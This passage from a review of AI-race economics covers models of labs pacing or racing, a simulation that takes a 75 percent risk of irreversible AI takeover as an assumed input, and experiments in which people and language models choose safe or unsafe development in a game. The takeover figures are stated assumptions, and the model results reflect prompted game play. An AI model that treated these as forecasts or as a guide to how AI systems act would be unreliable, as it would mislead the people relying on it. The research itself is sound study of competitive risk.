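| Hazard per year | Disaster within ten years of racing | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibrium strategies | Longest lag that allows pacing |
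|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33% | 11.1 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | 42% | 9.5 | 10 | Both | 1.0 years |
| 7% | 50% | 8.3 | 10 | Both | 4.7 years |
| 9% | 59% | 7.1 | 10 | Both | 14.1 years |
| 12% | 70% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing | Any |

At 7 percent the firms face a coordination problem. A firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival races forever gets 4.5 instead of 8.3, because it falls behind and the rival's racing still risks disaster. At 4 percent the firms don't have this problem because both prefer the race, though outsiders exposed to the disaster may not.

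As in the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety research can backfire. If researchers cut the hazard above the safe level from 12 to 4 percent, the firms switch from pacing, which carries no risk, to a race with a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Faster progress of the safe level favours pacing instead. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the boundaries to 3 and 6 percent, so pacing becomes possible even at a hazard of 4 percent. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing, as does patience if the hazard rises with distance. But when the hazard rises in a straight line from zero, a racing equilibrium can still exist however close g is to full speed.

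The starting point also matters, because firms that have already passed the safe level must go through a dangerous pause before they can pace without risk. With a hazard of 7 percent, two firms that are level with each other and following the pacing strategy will wait only if safety can catch up within about 1.7 years, and otherwise they keep racing. An industry that delays slowing down may therefore lose the incentive to do so.

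Under the paper's assumptions, firms that can condition their behaviour on the past can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone departs from it, provided that pacing leaves each firm at least as well off as racing. In some cases, they can do even better by taking turns to develop riskily. But when danger is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only outcome from a level start, even if firms can condition their behaviour on the past.

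### Hidden progress

Companies often have more capable systems inside the firm than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Rivals see a system only when its owner deploys it, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead equal to (1 − g) times the lag before its rival reacts. The rival may then race too, but it never closes the gap, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. In the example, cheating becomes worthwhile once the lag exceeds 4.7 years if the hazard is 7 percent, but a lag of one year is enough if the hazard is 5.5 percent.

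A lag of six months would raise the lower boundary for pacing only from 5 to about 5.25 percent. However, the longest lag that pacing can survive depends on how fast the industry moves. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit of 4.7 years would shrink to less than six months. Above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag, but joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag when firms cannot see each other's current progress.

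Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator embedded in the company. Unlike knowledge of a rival's ability in a one-shot race, this information helps because a firm can act on it before the rival's lead has grown. The model covers only dangers that begin with deployment. If internal systems can cause a disaster before they are deployed, a firm that keeps its progress secret also hides that risk.

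### Deploying early at an expected loss

Restraint fails completely in the model of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a later draft of his work on the suicide region. Two players decide when to deploy a technology, and the first to do so ends the game. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, S the follower's share of the prize, and q the probability that the technology is safe, which rises with the time spent on research. The payoffs are

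leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following, as it did in the winner's-risk contest. Moving first is therefore better whenever (1 − 2S)qV exceeds I.

Suppose that V = 50, I = 10, D = 1,000 and S = 0. A firm with no rival would wait until q reached 96 percent, and two firms deciding together would wait until it reached 98 percent. If they compete, leading is better than following once q passes 20 percent. A firm that expects its rival to deploy on some later date does better to deploy just before that date. Both firms can reason this way, so the date moves earlier until leading and following have equal payoffs. Deployment then carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and making D ten times as large would not delay it.

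Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as D grows. Firms deploy at the same point however large the catastrophe is, but a larger catastrophe moves the point at which deployment would be worthwhile further away.

A larger D does hasten deployment if each player thinks itself the safer one. A firm that expects its own technology to be five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's gains 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 by deploying first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the firm would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

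Tan places the model in the theory of real options, which values the right to postpone an investment, but his thresholds don't account for uncertainty about the future value of the prize. He acknowledges that they compare payoffs at a single moment. The conclusion that firms must race also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if they don't. At q = 90 percent, deploying first brings −65 and following brings −100, but if neither deploys, both get 0, so a firm that was sure its rival would wait would also wait.

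Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which players choose whether to race and can cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. His result is persuasive when a single move decides the race and the rival cannot respond to it. If the technology instead advances in visible steps, each step gives the rival time to respond, and a larger catastrophe then makes mutual restraint more attractive, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

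Among Tan's remedies, sharing the prize directly reduces the incentive to be first. At q = 90 percent, the follower would need 48 percent of the prize for players to delay deployment until it benefited them both. Private liability would have to equal twice D, an amount he concedes nobody could post for a global disaster. Monitoring slows the race while the rival is far from success, but it could make a player speed up at the last minute on learning that the rival is close. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players but leaves the formal analysis to later work.

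### Waiting for a rival to go first

Firms can learn from a survivable disaster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy a technology in the first of two periods or wait. Deployment reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. A firm that waits can run tests, which may be imperfect. It can also learn from its rival's experience, because the two technologies are likely to share flaws. The first firm to deploy gains a lasting advantage in market share, and a firm that deploys an unsafe technology pays for only part of the harm it causes.

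A simple example shows how this can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both firms' technologies are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A safe technology earns each firm 0.5 per period, but if only one firm deploys in the first period, it earns 0.7 in the second and its rival earns 0.3. An unsafe deployment costs the firm 5.4, and tests are perfect. If both firms wait, each expects 0.45. A firm that deploys early while the other waits expects 0.54, so waiting isn't stable. Both firms therefore deploy early, and each expects only 0.36.

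If the tests are useless and an unsafe deployment causes a loss of 12, a firm that deploys alone expects to lose 0.12, while its rival learns from the result and expects to gain 0.27. Together the firms would expect to gain 0.15 if one deployed first, but neither will do so.

In the full model, Choi and colleagues find that firms rush when the probability of danger is low. At intermediate probabilities too few firms deploy early, and at high probabilities none do, which is also what the firms would choose together. The first-mover advantage and similarity between the technologies both make a rush more likely. Similarity does so because being first brings a lasting advantage over a rival only if the rival's technology also turns out to be safe. Sometimes firms rush only because each expects the others to, and in those cases there is also an equilibrium without a rush.

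In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits gains information and avoids the loss from its own failure, whereas the follower in Tan's model suffers the whole catastrophe and learns nothing it can use. Choi and colleagues' model therefore fits harmful but reversible failures, such as a faulty product that a company can withdraw. When a catastrophe would ruin all players, they have little incentive to let somebody else go first.

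### What makes restraint self-enforcing

Firms can sustain restraint without an outside authority when stopping or slowing removes the danger, rivals notice cheating before it produces a valuable lead, and each firm expects the others to respond. The danger must also outweigh the growth that firms give up. Patience lets restraint hold under a wider range of conditions if, as in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm must accept an immediate loss while it waits for its rivals to respond.

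Restraint fails if one final move wins the prize, if danger persists at a constant level after everyone has stopped, or if some competitor will never stop. Near the edge of the range in which restraint holds, a long delay or a little distrust can also make it fail.

Apart from the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin*, the formal results on stopping and slowing concern two competitors. With a shared threshold, one competitor's refusal to stop is enough to keep the race dangerous, and it is harder to get everyone to be willing when there are more competitors. If each competitor independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, all of them are willing 81 percent of the time when there are two and 35 percent of the time when there are ten.

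## Simulation: catastrophe risk with numbers assumed for AI laboratories

The probabilities in the theory sections come from values chosen for illustration. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint dated November 2026, Texas A&M economist Li Gan instead takes his values from a scenario for AI development. Three labs race through a takeoff period, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. It begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field.

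The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for regulation. It supposes that three leading companies at full speed would need 18 months for the takeoff and run a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict limits on risk could reduce that risk to around 40 percent. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. The 18 months and the 75 percent are therefore only assumptions in the simulation.

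### From research to catastrophe

Each lab makes a single choice, the share x of its computing power that goes to capability research, and keeps to it throughout. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the speed of progress. Under these assumptions, a lab completes the takeoff after

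T = 12·log₂[1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x)] months.

A share of 50 percent gives 18 months, and a share of 25 percent gives 22.1. Halving the share adds only about four months because a slower lab does its later research on much more powerful hardware.

The hazard rate comes from using a model of a given capability, which is dangerous for every month it remains in use, and from training a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. In the baseline, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

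That balance depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured this, as Gan writes in an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He derives a value from the 40 percent figure by assuming that the strict limits would work like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project does not equate the two. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

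### How a lab weighs a month

This is an independent-risk model, since any lab's technology can cause the catastrophe. A lab that survives keeps a business, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much as that business. The chance of winning depends on the differences between arrival dates:

p_i = e^(−m·T_i) / (sum of e^(−m·T_j) over all labs j),

where e is 2.718 and m is the decisiveness, now measured per month. Gan writes κ for m and calls it contest sensitivity. He uses π for the prize's share of the whole industry's value, which is one half in the baseline. The prize ratio π in the sense used so far is 3.

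Suppose that one of N equal labs speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. It gains r = 0.25 percent because it waits less for its money, and

mπ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ)

because its odds improve. The second term is Polborn's expression again, with m in place of α. Set against these gains is the extra danger. Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, would fall if all labs took a month longer. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.) A single lab accounts for only V/N, so racing labs settle where

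V = N·[r + mπ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ)].

A rule that sets the same research share for every lab doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and it takes the whole hazard into account. The best rule for the labs therefore stops at V = r.

At a research share of 50 percent, V is 8.3 percent a month. Gan sets m to 0.075, the value that makes racing labs settle at this share. At this value, a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning.

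Serving customers earns nothing in the model, so this fit implies that only the danger of catastrophe keeps labs from putting more than half their computing power into research. Real labs also reserve computing power for paying customers. If that revenue partly explains why they stop at 50 percent, the contest must give them a stronger incentive to do research than the fitted value implies.

### The main results

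| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
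| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The first row reproduces the scenario, and the others show what the model implies when something changes. Under the best common rule, labs almost stop capability research and wait for better hardware. Such a small share is enough to finish because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. The rule also depends on nobody else overtaking the labs in the meantime. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so for a purely American rule, the 47 percent in the last row is more relevant than the 6 percent. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), covers restraint between countries.

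The prize ratio matters as much as the decisiveness. A lab with a ratio of 3 would give up a safe defeat for a one-in-four chance of victory and a three-in-four chance of catastrophe. That may describe a company that counts only its market value, but it hardly describes the people who run it, who would suffer the disaster themselves. Lowering the ratio to 1 with m unchanged reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. At the ratio of 0.1 used in most of the earlier examples, interpolating between the published results gives about 17 percent.

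The assumed racing speed determines only the combined effect of the prize and the decisiveness, so the right ratio cannot be inferred from it. With a ratio of 0.1, labs would still choose a research share of 50 percent if a one-month head start more than tripled their odds against a rival.

### The contest and the uncounted harm

Racing labs move faster than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and ignore the harm that their own speed does to their rivals. The racing condition multiplies these two effects. Impatience alone contributes 0.25 percent a month, and the contest adds 2.5 points, for a total of 2.75 percent. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard, which triples the total to 8.3 percent.

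If speed no longer affects the prize, labs stop at 0.75 percent a month, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 12 percent. This closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule's 6 percent. If labs instead first count the harm to rivals in full while still competing, they stop at 2.75 percent a month, and the catastrophe probability is 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

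He repeats the exercise for a full-speed catastrophe probability of 25 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, an average of 44 percent. The claim that the contest accounts for over ninety percent of the gap therefore holds only with both a high level of danger and one particular order of counting.

As Gan acknowledges, the fit also builds in much of the contest's importance. A research share of 50 percent requires 8.3 percent a month. Impatience and uncounted harm together supply 0.75 percent, so the contest has to supply the rest.

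### Where the fit fails

No value of m makes 50 percent an equilibrium if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same 75 percent risk in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay removes 10.8 points of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 through extra exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4. A lab whose rivals choose 50 percent then does better by slowing almost to zero or by racing at the maximum.

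If m stays at 0.075, labs race at the maximum, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 percent for a nine-month takeoff and 79 percent for a 12-month one. Labs therefore still race when the takeoff is short, but the fitted value no longer has a basis. This matters because the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, as Gan reports, gives median takeoff periods of between nine and 18 months.

The fit also fails when the full-speed catastrophe probability is below about 12 percent, because impatience and uncounted harm are then enough to push labs past a 50 percent research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, but points out that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate. Still, if the danger is that low, impatience and uncounted harm can explain fast development in the model without a contest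 for a prize.

Gan used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. The arrival times in the table follow from the formula for T, and the probabilities are consistent with the values of V, so the arithmetic appears sound. Nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication, and Gan also wrote the companion papers that use the same takeoff model.

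### Two ways to add laboratories

In the baseline, each lab carries 1/N of the hazard, so the total danger at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each counts a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The value of V at which they stop rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

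This assumption isolates the labs' incentives, but it is unrealistic when new labs enter, since a fourth lab would not make the first three safer. Gan therefore also fixes the hazard of each lab at a third of the baseline total. How much of the hazard a lab takes into account then no longer depends on N. As in Polborn's model, the incentive from the contest is strongest at N = 1 + √(1 + π), which is exactly three labs when the prize ratio is 3.

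The table compares the two versions. The figures for a fixed hazard per lab are approximate because they are interpolated from Gan's published results.

| Labs | Total hazard fixed: research share | Total hazard fixed: catastrophe probability | Hazard per lab fixed: research share | Hazard per lab fixed: catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
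| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

With a fixed hazard per lab, each lab does about as much research when there are five labs as when there are two, but there are two and a half times as many sources of danger. Total risk rises with the number of labs in both versions, and the largest increase by far is from one lab to two. Gan found this rise numerically for one to five labs and does not claim to have proved it in general.

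Each new lab also brings its own computing power, whereas firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Their result therefore applies better to breaking up an existing company.

### One lab's restraint

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent on its own, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. A milder limit achieves only a slightly larger fraction of its full effect when one lab adopts it alone. A 10 percent limit reduces the probability to 68 percent if one lab adopts it and to 52 percent if all three do.

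A lab would hesitate to slow down alone because its expected payoff would fall. Relative to the value of a lab's business without the prize, each lab expects 0.48 from the race. A lab that slows to 0.06 percent expects only 0.38, because its chance of winning drops from a third to about 1 percent, while each rival's payoff rises to 1.01. Under a common rule, all three would expect 1.59. A lab that alone adopts a limit of 10 percent would still expect about 0.47, and its restraint would bring a modest benefit to everyone.

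When one lab holds back, its rivals don't always slow down. Each rival now has a better chance of the prize, so it gains more from a further head start but also has more to lose in a catastrophe. When one of three labs holds back slightly, the greater potential loss outweighs the greater gain only if the prize ratio is above its baseline value of 3. At a ratio of 0.1, the rivals would speed up slightly. In the winner's-risk contest, rivals do slow down when another lab holds back.

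A promise by all three labs to keep to the common share would not hold without enforcement, since each would gain by speeding up again. But labs choose only once in Gan's model, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's, so this result applies mainly when labs cannot observe or react to a breach in time.

### Full publication and the White House Accord

In the model, labs also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately publishes all its capability findings. One lab's research then moves every lab forward equally, so no lab can gain a lead. Publishing also removes the uncounted harm, because a lab that adds to the common effort brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion, and so weighs the full danger of each month saved.

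The AI Futures Project uses a related argument for making companies publish their safety research. A company that secretly used computing power meant for safety research to do capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

Gan presents full publication as an ideal case. If labs delay publication, the contest partly returns, and if they keep some research private, they again have a reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use what the labs publish.

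Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Within the model this is true almost by definition, since a lab's choice of speed depends only on the danger, its impatience and the prize.

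His estimates of what the audits could achieve through safety are more informative. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would increase their research share to the remaining 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. With a common rule on research as well, it would fall to 4 percent. If the audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the probability would fall to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up and bring it back up to 66 percent.

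Extra safety spending therefore helps even when labs respond by racing faster, but adding a limit on capability research helps much more. The AI Futures Project likewise pairs a 25 percent minimum for safety with a 70 percent minimum for serving customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

The model leaves out two other ways audits could slow a race. An auditor's findings might lead a company to postpone a system, and audits could also show companies that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. The second would require companies to share the results, which the Accord does not oblige them to publish.

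## Controlled experiments with people and language models

The theory and Gan's simulation both assume that competitors choose the equilibrium effort, but people in laboratory contests usually choose more. In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money, decides how much of it to spend on a chance of a cash prize, and wins with a probability equal to their share of total spending. This is the ordinary contest with α = 1. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that average spending across 30 such experiments was 72 percent above equilibrium. Three players who overspend by that much together spend about 15 percent more than the prize is worth, and in some experiments participants lost money on average.

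Part of the excess spending seems to come from a wish to win for its own sake. Sheremeta had participants compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who spent money just to be named the winner also spent more when the prize was real. Other explanations are mistakes, impulsiveness, and a wish to earn more than the other players.

The explanation affects how far the result applies to dangerous contests. If the wish to win accounts for all the excess effort, people behave as if the prize were 72 percent larger. In Polborn's contest with two players and α = 1, raising the prize ratio π by that much, from 0.1 to 0.172, would increase the probability of catastrophe from 2.3 to 3.8 percent. If mistakes are the main cause, a company that can check its plans may stay closer to the equilibrium.

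The theory is better at predicting the direction of change. Sheremeta finds that effort rises with the prize and falls when luck matters more, which supports the roles of π and α in the models. Weaker players also spend less when they face a stronger opponent.

### What happens as groups grow

In the ordinary contest, equilibrium effort per player falls as the number of players rises. Polborn's result that larger fields are safer depends on a similar fall in risky effort. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) tested the ordinary-contest prediction with groups of two, four and nine. Each participant had 1,200 units to spend and the prize was 1,000, so equilibrium spending per person was 250 in pairs, 188 in groups of four and 99 in groups of nine.

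Average spending per person hardly changed with the size of the group. Groups of nine spent a total of almost three times the value of the prize, or about 330 per person. If eight participants each spend that much, the ninth does best to spend nothing.

Lim and colleagues attribute the result to noisy choice. A person who picked a number at random would spend 600 on average in a group of any size, so randomness raises spending most where equilibrium spending is lowest. Participants in small groups tended to change their spending in the direction that would have earned them more, while those in large groups were as likely to change it in the wrong direction.

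Other experiments give mixed results. Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford (2003) generally found that people spent less against more opponents, although those in five-player contests spent more than those in contests of two or four. *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2021) compared groups of two and three over 25 rounds, with a prize of 180 and equilibrium bids of 45 for groups of two and 40 for groups of three. Overall, bids did not differ between the two group sizes.

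The experiment also varied whether people kept the same opponents. Pairs who stayed together bid less than pairs who changed partners every round, but keeping the same opponents made no difference in groups of three. Baik and colleagues suggest that a person in a pair can answer a high bid with a high bid and a low bid with a low one, whereas in a group of three the same response also affects the third player, who may have done nothing to provoke it. This fits the theory of races in which competitors react to each other.

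If group size affected risky effort as little as it affected spending in Lim and colleagues' study, contests with more players would be more dangerous than the theory predicts. At α = 1 and π = 0.1, the theory predicts that each of two players takes a 2.3 percent risk, whether they share a threshold or have independent risks. If each of ten players took that same risk, the probability of catastrophe would be 2.3 percent with a shared threshold, instead of the predicted 0.9 percent, and 21 percent with independent risks, instead of 8.5 percent. But the study's participants were weighing a chance of winning against money, and they might respond differently to a risk of catastrophe.

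### A race between two imaginary companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, more closely resembles a technology race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players choose between Safe development, which moves their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 points and Safe earns 1, while against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns 2 and Safe earns 0.6.

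The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it ends after each round with a probability of 20 percent, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Each tied player faces a setback risk based on their own choices in the same way. A loser keeps the points earned during the rounds, regardless of how often they chose Unsafe.

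The table gives each player's expected payoff when both stick to one choice throughout. It also compares the equilibrium share of Unsafe choices with the observed share from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Only Unsafe player | Only Safe player | Unsafe in equilibrium | Unsafe chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 100% | 64% |
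| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 0% | 56% |

At a maximum of 60 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe each earn less than half of what two Safe players earn, but a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only 5.4. This dilemma also appears in the theory, although here the loss comes from each winner's own setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would predict their play. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing the first results, they added the 10 percent treatment, in which people chose Unsafe somewhat more often. But the treatments ran one after another and drew on different populations. South Africans made up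 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment and 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. Nationality did not significantly predict choices, but the comparison is still weaker than one with random assignment to treatments.

### Comparing people with the equilibrium

The equilibrium in the table comes from a simplified game with four strategies. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At 10 and 60 percent, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and copy the rival, so both players keep choosing Safe.

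People responded to the danger much less than predicted. They were more cautious than the equilibrium in two treatments and far more reckless in the third. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The model best matched people's choices when higher earnings gave a strategy only a slight advantage in spreading, so the fit is weak evidence about whether people played strategically.

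The prediction of complete safety at 90 percent risk also depends on limiting players to the four strategies. Against a rival who starts Safe and then copies, a player who chose Unsafe only in the fifth round, the first that can end the race, would expect about 61 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. If players could use that strategy, complete safety would not be an equilibrium even at the highest risk.

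### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The title's claim comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. The result is only just statistically significant when the analysis controls for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113).

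The pattern also depends on what the players chose in the previous round. After both chose Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player ahead was more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that assumes position has the same effect in every situation, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not reliably. Part of this association arises because people who tend to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

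The rival's last move was a much better predictor. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it too. This fits models in which competitors match each other's recklessness. However, each pair's choices depend on their whole shared history, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a single move.

In most contests that Sheremeta surveys, by contrast, weaker or trailing players tend to give up rather than try harder. The difference makes sense because effort in those contests costs money, while Unsafe development pays more in every round. The theory of followers' risk-taking predicts a similar difference between followers who can gamble and those who can only spend.

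### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the race. The team includes both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three models from Google's Gemini family ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

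The next table gives the results by maximum risk and number of players. The figures for people exclude the first round. The paper does not break down the results this way for the Claude models, and only the two OpenAI models played in larger groups.

| Players | Who chose | Unsafe at 10% | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
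| 2 | GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| 3 | GPT-5-nano | 17.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5-nano | 21.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| 5 | GPT-5-nano | 20.2% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| 3 | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82.4% |
| 4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.4% |
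| 5 | GPT-5.4-nano | 80.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but at 90 percent they were still far from the complete safety that the four-strategy equilibrium predicts. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its average Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests it was already playing safe at 60 percent risk. Two copies of a model that plays safe at that risk earn the 59 points of mutual safety, an outcome that the four-strategy equilibrium rules out.

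People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A model that resembles people on average may also follow different rules. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. For people, the rival's last move was by far the best predictor, and Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to this among the seven models.

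The wording of the prompt can affect a model's choices more than anything in the game. The researchers told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by comparison, had almost no relation to how they played.

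It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Larger models probably do better, but they were not tested. The results for all the models therefore show how they responded to particular prompts and are poor evidence of how an AI system would act for a real company.

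### More than two companies

Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Averaged over the three risk levels, GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent.

Each combination of model, risk level and group size was tested in only ten races, and choices within a race depend on one another, so differences of this size could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-nano's increase from about 55 percent with two players to 84 percent with three is larger, but the two-player races came from a separate set of runs with different prompts.

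The payoffs also change with the number of players. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point per round in a pair, 0 in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. A model that became more reckless in a larger group might be reacting to those payoffs rather than to the number of rivals. These races therefore cannot show whether more competitors make a contest more dangerous.

Position had no stable effect either. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. As with people, choosing Unsafe often puts a player ahead, and that alone could produce the reversal.

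### A private setback is not a shared catastrophe

The main limit of both AI-race experiments, as both papers acknowledge, is that they do not test a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A setback affects only the winner's own payoff, or each tied player's separately, so a rival's recklessness can make a player lose the race but cannot destroy what the player has earned.

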